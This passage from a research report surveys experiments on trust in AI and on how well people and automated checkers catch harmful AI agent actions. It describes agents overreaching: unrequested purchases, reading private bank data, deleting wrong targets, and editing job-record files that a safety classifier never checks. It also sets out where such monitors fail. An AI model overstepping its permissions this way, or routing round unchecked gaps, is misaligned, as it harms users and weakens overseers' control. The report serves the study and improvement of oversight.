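The researchers' next experiments relaxed the all-or-nothing choice. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict high school students' percentiles on a mathematics test, and told them in advance that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some participants could only use the model's forecasts unchanged, while others could adjust them within limits.

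| What participants could do with the model's forecasts | Chose the model, first experiment (288 people) | Chose the model, second experiment (816 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Overrule 10 of the 20 | 73% | – |
| Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 5 | – | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 2 | – | 68% |

People were almost as likely to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts by up to two percentiles as when they could adjust them by up to ten. Those with the two-percentile limit moved the forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles on average. People with some control also made more accurate forecasts and earned more than those with none, because more of them relied on the model.

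In both experiments people had read about the model's errors but had not yet experienced them. A third experiment, with 818 people, came closer to testing whether people keep using a model after it makes mistakes if they can adjust its forecasts. Participants made ten forecasts by an assigned method, learned how far off they had been, and then chose a method for ten more. More than 80 per cent in every group chose to use the model in some way. Of those who had been able to adjust its forecasts in the first round, 30 per cent chose to use them unchanged in the second, compared with 12 per cent of those who had been forced to accept them. But everyone could choose an adjustable version in the second round, so the experiment can't show how many people would have stopped using the model if they could only have used its forecasts unchanged.

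Limits on the adjustments improved accuracy too. In the second round, people who chose to adjust the forecasts by up to ten percentiles were off by 17.9 on average. The average error was 20.3 for people who could change the forecasts freely and 24.5 for people who used only their own judgment. People chose their own methods, so part of the gap may come from differences between the people in each group.

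The preference for control also applied to forecasts made by people. In another experiment with about 2,000 people, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants a model's forecasts and others the forecasts of an earlier participant, and described both as off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants could adjust the forecasts by five percentiles, the share who accepted the model rose from 46 to 69 per cent, and the share who accepted the person rose from 21 to 41 per cent. Whether or not they could make adjustments, participants were more willing to rely on the model than on a person with the same average error, the opposite of algorithm aversion.

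These results suggest that human control could help a software team do more than catch mistakes, since engineers may keep using an agent they can correct. Letting them edit the agent's plan might be enough control, without requiring 200 approvals a day. However, nobody in these experiments was supervising an agent, and moving a forecast by two percentiles can do much less harm than changing one word of a delete command.

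### Errors that a person would not make

*Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022), from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, reports two experiments on how large an AI's error has to be before people avoid using it. Participants chose between an AI and a human forecaster. They were averse to the AI when its error was larger than they would have expected from a human forecaster, but not merely because it did worse than they had expected of it. The aversion disappeared when the AI's error became smaller or the human's became larger.

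This is hard to fully reconcile with the airline experiments. Participants who had seen both forecasters estimated the model's average error at 6.5 ranks and their own at 8.3. By MIT's rule they had no reason to avoid the model, yet they bet on it less often than people who had seen neither. People may hold a model to a stricter standard when it would replace their own judgment. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was a stranger, although that comparison is between two separate experiments.

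If MIT's rule applies to coding agents, the kind of mistake matters more than the number of mistakes. Engineers would probably forgive an agent for a bug that a colleague might have written, but they would be less forgiving if it emptied a database table that any colleague would have known to leave alone, even if it made fewer mistakes overall.

By contrast, other experiments have found *algorithm appreciation*, a preference for algorithmic over human judgment. In *Human Trust in AI*, Irlenbusch (2026) reviewed economics experiments from 2020 to 2026 and concluded that how much people rely on an algorithm depends on the task, the information they have and who bears responsibility, and that people have no general tendency to distrust algorithms or defer to them. Irlenbusch also warns against treating every refusal to use an algorithm as a bias, since people may reject a useful system on principle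 or sensibly avoid an unreliable one.

### Early errors and late errors

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) directly tested how the timing of an error affects trust. They showed 364 people 14 images, each with an AI's verdict. Some participants acted as military operators looking for security risks, others as moderators looking for images harmful to children. The AI made either no mistakes or one false alarm, which was serious or minor and came on the first image, the last, or a random one in between. Participants then rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5.

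Average trust was slightly lower after an error on the last image (3.01) than after an error on the first (3.11). It was much lower when the late error was serious, averaging 2.72, compared with 3.35 after a minor error on the last image. Among the military operators, a serious error on the last image lowered trust by 0.85 points compared with no error.

Freel and colleagues found no significant effect among the moderators and suggest that lower stakes make people more forgiving. That may be right, but the estimated fall among the moderators was still 0.55 points. With 364 people divided among 16 conditions, or about 23 in each, a fall of that size could easily go undetected.

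Earlier findings conflict on whether early or late failures damage trust more. In one robot study that Freel and colleagues cite, a failure at the end of a task reduced trust more than one at the beginning or in the middle. In another, severe errors at the beginning did more damage. Lee and See's review of automation research also favoured the view that early failures are worse.

Some of the conflict probably comes from when researchers ask for ratings. If they ask straight after the last image, a late error is still fresh, whereas an early error has been followed by 13 correct answers. One participant described this recovery, from "bad AI tool" to "surprisingly really good AI tool". But the experiment required that participant to keep watching, and an engineer who switches an agent off after its first mistake never sees its later successes. People who have to keep using an AI may therefore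 forgive early errors easily, while those who are free to stop may do so. Freel and colleagues did not give anyone the option to stop, so their results can't settle whether early failure prevents people from adopting AI.

### Taking away an AI's freedom to act

A quiz tournament comes closer to a team's real choice, because the players could stop an AI from acting on its own and still get its advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players in nine teams over 24 matches. Before each round, every team picked two AI teammates from a pool of 16. Nicknames hid which models the AIs used, and the AIs' accuracy on the questions ranged from 30 to 80 per cent. Many used older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so their error rates are a poor guide to current systems, though the players' reactions may apply better to them.

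In one part of the game, an AI could interrupt a question and answer for its team without permission. If its answer was wrong, the team lost five points and none of its members could answer that question. Between questions, a team could "mute" an AI, which stopped it from answering alone for the rest of the game. In the other part, the team chose its own answer, then saw suggestions from both AIs, with explanations and confidence scores, and gave a final answer. Muted AIs still made suggestions in this part, so muting resembles moving an agent from acting alone back to only making suggestions.

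A single conspicuous mistake could make a team unwilling to keep using an AI. One AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 per cent confidence after the opening words of a question about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI.

Gor and colleagues compared when teams muted an AI with the best possible moment to do so, worked out afterwards from full knowledge of the questions and the AIs' behaviour. Teams muted too late in 73 per cent of cases, too early in 18 per cent and at the best moment in 9 per cent. Early mutings missed the best moment by an average of 9.8 questions in a game of 20, more than late ones did. Gor and colleagues also report that the average muting came 3.4 questions too early, and suggest that early mistakes prompt people to give up on an AI prematurely. That average doesn't fit the other figures,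 because 18 per cent of cases at 9.8 questions each can contribute only about 1.8 questions to it.

By one estimate, eight of the nine teams scored more by muting the AIs than they would have by leaving them active, and they captured 79 per cent of the largest possible gain. Wrong answers made up 29 per cent of the AIs' interruptions and 20 per cent of the players'. The ninth team, a strong one, muted too readily and missed points it could have scored. For most of these teams, using the AIs less after failures was a reasonable response to what they had seen, so a fall in use is not always disuse.

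When the players could see an AI's answer before deciding, they used it well. They failed to take up a correct AI answer in 3.9 per cent of opportunities, and a wrong one misled them in 1.7 per cent. Their own first answers were right 43 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for a randomly chosen AI and 82 per cent for the final answers. Despite the low average error rates, teams missed the right answer 64.5 per cent of the time when one AI agreed with their wrong answer and the other AI had the right one.

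The players also got better at using the AIs with practice, while seeing them fail all afternoon. When the two AIs disagreed, the teams' rate of picking the correct one rose from 27 to 75 per cent over the tournament. They chose teammates for later rounds roughly according to the AIs' actual performance, and this pattern was clearer in person than online.

Teams in other settings may well do worse. The players were experts with a strong interest in winning, and they learned the correct answer within minutes, whereas a software team may not discover a bad merge for weeks. The rules also gave every team two AIs in each round, so nobody could give up on AI altogether. Failures were not randomly assigned, so the results can't show how much of the muting any particular mistake caused.

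### Apologies and other repairs

Developers can have an AI apologise after a visible failure. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 online workers to compare three kinds of apology from a chatbot: a rote one, one that expressed empathy and one that explained the error. The workers generally preferred the explanation, but sometimes favoured empathy when the error involved bias. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, an online study of 37 people, participants rated AI agents that accepted the blame and apologised sincerely as more intelligent, more likeable and better at recovering from errors than agents that blamed others.

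These findings are about people's opinions of apologies, and neither shows that anyone went back to using the system. A correct explanation can help people work around the fault. For example, an engineer who reads "I ran the command on the live database because both databases have the same name" knows to rename one of them. A fluent but wrong explanation could lead the engineer to fix something that wasn't broken.

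An apology that restores trust could make matters worse if nobody has fixed the agent, because people would go back to relying on something that still fails at the same rate. Requiring approval for the agent's deletions and counting its error-free runs would give the software team better grounds for renewed trust than any apology, however it is worded.

### Avoiding an AI that has not failed

Use of an agent can fall for reasons other than its mistakes. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, demonstrated one such reason in a field experiment with 450 freelance workers on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work. The workers sorted images into categories. They gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could change their answer to match. The job paid $10, and 30 per cent of the workers would be offered a second job at double the rate. Scores from a human resources specialist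 would guide who got the offer.

Almog varied only what the specialist could see. The specialist saw the accuracy of every worker's final answers, and for some workers also saw how often they had switched to the AI's recommendation. Workers knew what the specialist could see about them, and all of them knew that the specialist had been told to judge how accurate they would be on the same task with the same AI.

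When their reliance was visible, workers switched to the AI's answer 26.2 per cent of the time instead of 30.5, and their accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 per cent. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers didn't get better at choosing when to follow the AI. Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their strong record on the platform made no difference.

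Workers seem to have feared looking unsure of themselves. After the task, they could choose one quality for the firm to mention in public feedback on their profile: effort, skill or confidence in their own judgment. The share who chose confidence more than doubled when the feedback would also show whether their use of AI was above or below average. The fear had some basis, because when Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another, with pay that depended on picking accurate partners, they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer.

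The effect is moderate, a relative fall of about 14 per cent in a half-hour job, but it matters for how a team interprets its own data. Mitchell and colleagues advised employers to watch approval rates for signs of careless review. If engineers know that a manager sees how often they accept the agent's proposals, some may reject good ones to look discerning. Acceptance would then fall without any loss of trust, and making the agent more reliable wouldn't fix it. This is an extrapolation, because Almog's workers were answering questions, not approving actions, but a team could easily test it by showing managers only the quality of the finished work for a month and seeing whether acceptance rises.

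### From a session to an organisation

None of these experiments measured whether an organisation abandoned an AI system.

| Research | Stated attitudes | Use | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, on seeing a model err | Confidence ratings | One choice, binding for up to ten forecasts | One short session |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, on control | Confidence and satisfaction | One choice, made after feedback in the third experiment | One short session |
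| Freel and colleagues | One trust rating at the end | Not measured | About 14 minutes |
| Gor and colleagues | Not measured | Muting, choice of teammates, answers adopted | Sessions of about two hours |
| Almog | Preferred wording of feedback | Recommendations adopted | A 30-minute job, with a second job for some |

Even within a session, how much people say they trust a model is an unreliable measure of whether they will use it. In the 2015 experiments, people who had seen the model perform were about as confident in it as in the human forecaster, yet most of them bet on the human. They were also less likely to choose the model than people who hadn't seen it perform, even when the difference in confidence between the two forecasters was the same. Engineers surveyed after a failure could likewise say they trust an agent about as much as themselves, even though they have gone back to working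 by hand.

It is harder to generalise from individual use to an organisation's decisions. A manager who has never used the agent may withdraw it after one serious deletion, against the wishes of engineers who find it useful. Or the company may keep paying for a tool that its staff stopped using months ago. Organisations also have time to reconsider, for example after a vendor fixes the fault, a colleague in another department reports good results, or a competitor's success makes managers try again. A participant who made one binding choice in a 20-minute session could not reconsider.

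The experiments indicate that seeing a system's errors can lower people's confidence in it and make them less likely to choose it soon afterwards, especially when they must accept its output unchanged or when the errors look worse than a person's. They don't establish that early failure prevents lasting adoption, and whether an early error does more lasting damage than a late one is still unknown. A direct test would give the same agent to many teams, arrange for a harmless but visible failure in the first week for some and in the eighth for others, and record for several months who stopped using it and who came back. Without such a test, the evidence on lasting abandonment has to come from companies that withdrew real systems, where early failure is one of several possible causes.

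## Experiments on whether people catch harmful actions

The models of approval depended heavily on the share of dangerous requests that a reviewer catches, and Turan had to assume that figure. In experiments in 2026, people put in charge of AI agents stopped between 14 and 60 per cent of the actions they should have refused, depending on what they had to judge and what else they were doing.

### One dangerous command per session

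Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and approved or refused an agent's requests. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage. Anthropic also tested auto mode, the automated checker in Claude Code, on the same commands.

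The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode's checker blocked 937, or 89 per cent, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers refused six that the checker allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110.

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

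In this study, adding the person to the checker would have stopped six more commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. People refused 15 per cent of the commands that the checker blocked but only 5 per cent of those it allowed, so they were less likely to catch the commands it missed. But these testers reviewed every request, and someone who saw only a few important ones might do better.

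The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. If the software team's engineer caught 17 per cent of dangerous actions in the first 50 requests and 5 per cent after that, reviewing all 200 actions would catch 8 per cent of the dangerous ones. Reviewing a sorted 50 that contain 80 per cent of them would catch about 14 per cent. Selective review does better, as in Turan's model, but either way at least 86 per cent of the dangerous actions go through. Rest breaks wouldn't fix most of the problem, because even an engineer who never tired would catch only 17 per cent.

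The decline may come from differences between testers rather than fatigue. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study never measured the same person early and late. The late figure comes only from people who reached 50 prompts, and someone who clicks without reading gets there sooner than someone who reads. If four fifths of the testers caught 20 per cent of dangerous commands and never reached 50 prompts, while the rest caught 5 per cent and did, the measured rate would fall from 17 to 5 per cent without anyone becoming less careful. Planting several dangerous commands in each person's session would separate the two explanations.

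The results also call for caution because Anthropic sells Claude Code and published them to justify making auto mode the default. It does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the checker refused, and a checker that blocked everything would score 100 per cent. The paid testers could also finish sooner by approving the deletion of an imaginary database, with no consequences for doing so. An engineer responsible for real customer records may read more carefully. However, Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts in ordinary use, so there is no obvious sign that real work makes people strict.

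Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions. These users had something at stake, but they also chose their own mode, and people may choose manual approval for riskier work. Auto mode would also look safer than it is if the safety systems flagged its sessions more readily for trivial reasons.

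If people catch only 14 per cent of clearly dangerous commands at an ordinary prompt, Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes personally makes sense only if they review those changes much more carefully.

### Everyday actions and rules written in advance

Other people have done much better than Anthropic's testers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, analysed how 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised a simulated personal assistant. In August 2026, they all went through the same scripted day of email, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 11 of which the day's tasks required. The other seven were *overreach*, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions, buying a $25 airport lounge pass and permanently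 deleting an old timesheet.

Yan compared three ways of deciding what the assistant could do. One group approved or refused every action. A second group had an automatic mode, in which a language model had already allowed eight actions and left the other ten for the participant to decide. The third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. For this group, five actions fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

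| | Approval of every action | Automatic mode | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Share of overreach stopped | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Share of overreach approved when people were asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules stopped the least overreach. After adjustment, they trailed the people who approved every action by 20 percentage points (95 per cent interval 8 to 32). They trailed the automatic mode by 14.5 points, but that gap was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The groups completed nearly all the required actions, so the stricter ones weren't simply refusing everything.

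Assignment was random at first, but Yan later recruited extra people for the rules group alone, which could have introduced a difference between the groups. In the initial sample of 94 people, which had only 16 rule-writers, the gap between the rules group and the full-approval group was slightly larger, at 25 points. The same 34 people made up the full-approval group in both samples, so their 40 per cent approval rate doesn't depend on the later recruits.

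The rules did little because most of them postponed the decision. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". When the assistant then asked, participants usually agreed. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Before the simulated day, participants had also said what they would want the assistant to do in particular cases. They later received 56 requests for overreaching actions to which they had answered "never", and they approved 24 of them.

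It is less clear why the rule-writers approved so much more than the other groups. People who chose "never" received no requests in that category, so the remaining requests went to people who may already have been more permissive. That can't explain the whole gap, because even counting the actions that "never" rules blocked, 60 per cent of all overreach went ahead in the rules group, compared with 40 per cent under full approval. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that the important protection was already in place, but Yan's experiment can't test that. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so asking the software team's engineers whether they feel in control would reveal little about how much overreach they stop.

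Unlike Claude Code's automatic mode, Yan's never blocked actions itself. The model flagged all seven overreaching actions, along with three that the tasks required, and left a person to decide whether to allow them. That person approved almost half of the overreach. If the model had blocked all ten flagged actions, it would have stopped all of the overreach, but also three of the 11 required actions.

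The results also bear on the argument for sorting requests before a person sees them, because a shorter list of more suspicious requests did not by itself make participants more careful. In the automatic mode, seven out of ten requests were overreach, compared with seven out of 18 under full approval. If people put in more effort when problems are common, as the incentive models predict, participants should have refused more in the automatic mode, but they refused slightly less. This is a weak test, since 18 requests are too few to tire anyone and participants didn't know how common overreach would be.

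### Why these people refused more

Under full approval, Yan's participants refused 60 per cent of overreaching actions, while Anthropic's testers refused 14 per cent of dangerous commands. Session length explains little of the difference, because the testers refused only about 17 per cent even at the start.

A more likely cause is how easy the requests were to understand. Yan's participants read a plain description of each action, with the amount of money, the recipient or the data involved. They could easily see that buying a lounge pass would cost money and that nobody had asked for one. A harmful shell command may look much like a harmless one, and even an experienced programmer has to work out what it would do.

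The two groups also had different jobs. Anthropic's testers had coding work to finish, and each prompt interrupted it. Yan's participants only had to supervise the assistant. They had also just answered eight questions about which actions an assistant should take alone, which probably made them more inclined to judge its actions. They saw overreach in 39 per cent of requests, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command per session.

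Participants in Yan's experiment could refuse an action without having spotted a danger, for example because they didn't want the $12 travel insurance. Under full supervision, approval ranged from 21 per cent for a public post announcing that the user was travelling to 88 per cent for a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many people would consider helpful. Overall approval was 40 per cent for all seven actions and 32 per cent when the call is excluded.

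Neither experiment varied these features one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown. The software team could easily test the first by showing a sentence such as "This deletes 41,000 customer records from the live database" above the command for half of its requests. It could then plant a few harmless fake requests in both halves and count the refusals. A program that checks the command's effect would have to write the sentence, because an agent that has confused the two databases would describe the wrong one.

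### Checking that misses the defect

Finished code gives a reviewer more time and more to examine than a permission prompt, which invites a quick answer. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied what people do with finished code. They recruited 44 people with at least basic Python skills and analysed data from 36, excluding six pilot participants and two incomplete sessions. Each person used a coding agent to complete six short programming tasks in two rounds of three.

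In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a visible failure, and one with a *silent defect*, a mistake that the automatic checks didn't detect. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but participants could find the mistake by entering a charge and an equal refund and checking whether the balance was zero.

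Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond the required checks, but in 23 cases it was generic, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases, they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but they failed to recognise what it meant in five of these, and recognised the defect but failed to fix it in another four.

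In 79 per cent of the 43 cases where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Participants got better at catching silent defects over the session, fixing 28 per cent in the first round and 51 per cent in the second. They did extra checks just as often in both rounds, but recognised the defect in 54 per cent of cases in the second, up from 31 per cent in the first. This is the opposite of the decline among Anthropic's testers. The most likely reason is that participants saw the true results of their first three tasks before starting the second round. One participant, who had been sure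 that all three had succeeded, learned that one had failed, suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly. But every participant got this feedback, so practice alone could also explain the improvement. If feedback is the cause, planted errors would help the software team's engineers catch defects as well as measure their attention, provided the engineers find out soon afterwards what they missed.

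A visible failure had a less certain effect. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a visible failure, and in one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people check carefully again, but that a single success is enough to make them less careful.

This reading does not explain why the rate fell as low as 9 per cent. Participants who met the silent defect before the visible failure fixed about 39 per cent, and people should return to roughly that rate if the effect of a failure simply wore off. The 11 cases also came from only six people, and some defects were much harder than others, with success rates from 8 to 75 per cent. The difference between 12 in 24 and one in 11 survived adjustment for task difficulty, but the researchers call the evidence only suggestive. It justifies a larger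 experiment but is too weak to justify scheduling extra reviews after a failure.

The study also looked for physical signs of attention. Participants wore glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures. The watch's measures didn't reliably distinguish the defects that people fixed from those they missed, and the glasses' pulse readings were too noisy to use. The gaze results were inconsistent. Across all participants, people's eyes paused less often per minute in successful tasks, but among people who fixed one silent defect and missed another, their eyes paused more often in the successful task.

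Time spent on a task was a better sign of whether people caught the silent defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, and in the successful tasks they spent a larger share of that time not typing. This gives some support to Mitchell and colleagues' suggestion that employers monitor review times. But part of the gap exists because people who found the defect then spent time repairing it.

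### Better AI and less effort

An earlier experiment varied the quality of the AI, which all these experiments held fixed. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper, Dell'Acqua argued that a more accurate AI can lead to worse decisions because people stop thinking for themselves.

In Dell'Acqua's mathematical model, a recruiter decides whether a candidate is good enough. The recruiter can follow the AI or read the application, which takes effort *C* and always gives the right answer. A correct decision is worth 1, so following the AI is better when its signal leaves a chance of error below *C*. If *C* is 0.1, the recruiter reads the application only when there is more than a 10 per cent chance that the AI is wrong.

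A recruiter with a useless AI reads everything and makes no mistakes, while one with a perfect AI doesn't need to read anything. In between, the recruiter accepts some recommendations that are probably right, and a few turn out to be wrong. Accuracy therefore falls at first as the AI improves, then rises. This assumes that effort guarantees the right answer, which is unrealistic, and Dell'Acqua acknowledges that the curve would be lopsided without that assumption. There would still be a tension between the AI's accuracy and the person's effort.

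To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters, who charged about $40 an hour on average and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each judged 44 applications for a software job solely on the candidate's mathematical ability. The applications used records from an international survey that had tested adults' numeracy, so the right answers were known. Recruiters judged the first four applications alone and the next eight with any AI help they had been assigned, learning after each whether they were right. The remaining 32 counted towards the results.

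An experiment randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time, 85 per cent of the time, or essentially always. Recruiters with an AI knew how accurate it was. Those with the 85 per cent AI made less accurate decisions than those with the 75 per cent AI. They also spent less time on each application and followed recommendations more automatically, while recruiters with the weaker AI got better at working with it over time. The result came mainly from more experienced recruiters. They improved on the weaker AI's advice, but with the near-perfect AI their independence made them do worse than inexperienced colleagues.

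The experiment studied recruiters rather than engineers approving commands, and even the better AI was wrong 15 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent of actions for the software team's agent. The two AIs also used different algorithms, so the weaker one's mistakes may have been easier to spot, though that wouldn't explain why recruiters with the stronger AI spent less time. The experiment is good evidence that people's effort depends on the AI's quality, but weaker evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere.

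HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a 2026 summary of the experiment from Harvard Business School, recommends changing the interface rather than choosing a worse agent. For example, it suggests marking borderline cases as uncertain or asking people to engage with a case before they see the AI's recommendation.

For the software team, the effect would have to be large to cancel out a real improvement in the agent. Suppose the agent proposes four dangerous actions a day and the engineer catches 60 per cent of them, so that 1.6 get through. If a better agent proposes only two, the engineer's catch rate would have to fall below 20 per cent for more to get through than before. Anthropic's testers caught only 14 per cent. With a reviewer like that, an agent that made 14 per cent fewer dangerous proposals would do no more harm than the old one, even if the reviewer stopped reading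 altogether. Dell'Acqua's warning therefore matters most for teams whose people still check carefully.

### An independent test of the checker

If people catch so few harmful actions, safety depends largely on whether the automated checker really catches 89 per cent of them. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April and found that it missed 81 per cent of unsafe actions.

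They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a shared computing cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. The requests were ordinary but risky to misread. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel a stale job for ticket 4812 when the same list included similarly named jobs, some belonging to colleagues. Fixed rules determined which targets each request covered. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked in an isolated container with simulated tools.

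It attempted 253 actions that would change something. Another Claude model compared each action with the rules to decide whether it was safe. A person checked 50 of these judgments and agreed with 44.

| | Unsafe actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands and other actions that the classifier checks | 91 | 64 (70%) | 69 | 22 (32%) |
| File edits inside the project, which it doesn't check | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
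| All | 142 | 115 (81%) | 111 | 22 (20%) |

Auto mode's classifier doesn't check edits to project files because people can reverse them. In this test, though, the project folder also held files that recorded the state of running jobs and stored data. When the agent couldn't find the proper command for cancelling a job, it often edited the record instead. It was using the tool it had, not trying to evade the classifier. Some of these edits were unsafe, and the classifier checked none of them.

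If the classifier had caught 89 per cent of the unsafe commands in this test, auto mode would still have missed 43 per cent of all unsafe actions, because the file edits went unchecked. The increase from 11 to 43 per cent therefore comes from the unchecked file edits, and the increase from 43 to 81 per cent comes from the classifier missing more than 11 per cent of the unsafe commands it checked.

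Those commands were much harder to judge than the ones in Anthropic's study. Anthropic substituted a clearly dangerous command, whereas Ji's agent usually did something close to what the user wanted, but to the wrong target. The classifier blocked 30 per cent of the unsafe commands and 32 per cent of the safe ones, so overall it did not distinguish between them. This is probably because the classifier doesn't receive tool results, so it didn't have the list showing which job belonged to whom.

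Auto mode's performance varied by task. On the job-cancelling task, it stopped 15 of 32 unsafe actions and only six of 57 safe ones. The task of deleting stored files accounted for 78 of the 115 misses, many of which were unchecked edits. Leaving that task out lowers the overall miss rate from 81 to 64 per cent, still far above Anthropic's 11 per cent.

Auto mode didn't clearly catch more unsafe actions when requests were more explicit. It missed 81 per cent of them when the user gave an explicit command and 88 per cent when the instruction was vaguest, with no steady trend in between. It was more cautious when the work affected shared or live systems, where it missed 75 per cent of unsafe actions, compared with 88 per cent otherwise. But it also blocked 35 per cent of safe actions there, compared with 9 per cent otherwise.

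The checker therefore made little difference overall. The agent completed 38 of the 128 tasks safely with no permission checks and 42 with auto mode. Ji and colleagues credit the checker with an improvement on tasks that involved restarting services, from 14 to 19 of 32, but it correctly blocked only one unsafe action there, so most of that improvement probably came from ordinary variation between runs.

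Ji and colleagues stress that their findings do not contradict Anthropic's result. Before their test, Anthropic had reported that auto mode missed 17 per cent of real cases in which an agent exceeded its authority and wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of safe actions in ordinary use. Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, which happens less often in ordinary work. Anthropic has also strengthened the classifier since April, so the old miss rate may no longer hold. Nobody has published a rerun of the 128 requests on the newer version.

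A team's miss rate depends on its mix of dangerous actions. If one in ten resembled those in Ji's test and the rest resembled those in Anthropic's, the checker would miss 18 per cent of them. If half resembled Ji's, it would miss 46 per cent. A team whose agent mostly writes code inside a private copy may be near the lower figure, while one that uses its agent to clean up shared servers should expect a rate closer to the higher one.

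Ji and colleagues didn't test ambiguous requests, so it is unknown whether people would do better on them. Anthropic's testers approved 86 per cent of plainly dangerous commands, and a job number that differs by one digit is harder to notice. But a user knows which jobs are their own, and the checker doesn't have that information. To use this knowledge, the software team could have the agent list the exact records it is about to delete, with their owners, and ask the user to strike out any that don't belong. The team could also move files that control live systems out of the project folder, so that the classifier at least examines changes to them.

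## What usage records show about approval and review

Records of real work show how often people approve, refuse and interrupt an agent's actions. Judging whether they were right to do so takes further evidence, because usually nobody has worked out which actions were harmful. In an experiment, the researchers know which commands are dangerous because they wrote them, but records of real work cover far more people, and those people have something to lose.

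### How supervision changes with experience

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the public API, through which other companies use Anthropic's models. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, in which the agent never asks permission, in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with about ten sessions, according to notes on the analysis at jc-aiwiki. A turn is the work an agent does from a user's message until it next stops.

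Anthropic thinks experienced users supervise differently rather than less, because they stop checking each action and step in when something needs correcting. There is good reason to expect this, since an engineer who approves each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, while an engineer without prompts has to interrupt. Interruptions should therefore rise as people give up manual approval, even if nobody becomes more careful.

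The rise in interruptions from 5 to 9 per cent of turns fits this explanation, but it also fits a less reassuring one. Suppose every session has the same number of turns, and people interrupt 1 per cent of turns in sessions with prompts and 21 per cent in sessions without them. If the share of sessions without prompts goes from 20 to 40 per cent, the average interruption rate rises from 5 to 9 per cent. But people might instead interrupt equally often with and without prompts, and do so more as they gain experience. People who turned off the prompts would then have given up every chance to refuse an action and gained only four interruptions per 100 turns. Comparing interruption rates in sessions with and without prompts would show which explanation is closer.

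An interruption is also less useful than a refusal when an action takes effect immediately, and people may interrupt only because they have changed their minds. Among Anthropic's own staff, however, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. That could mean the agent needed less correction or that people were paying less attention.

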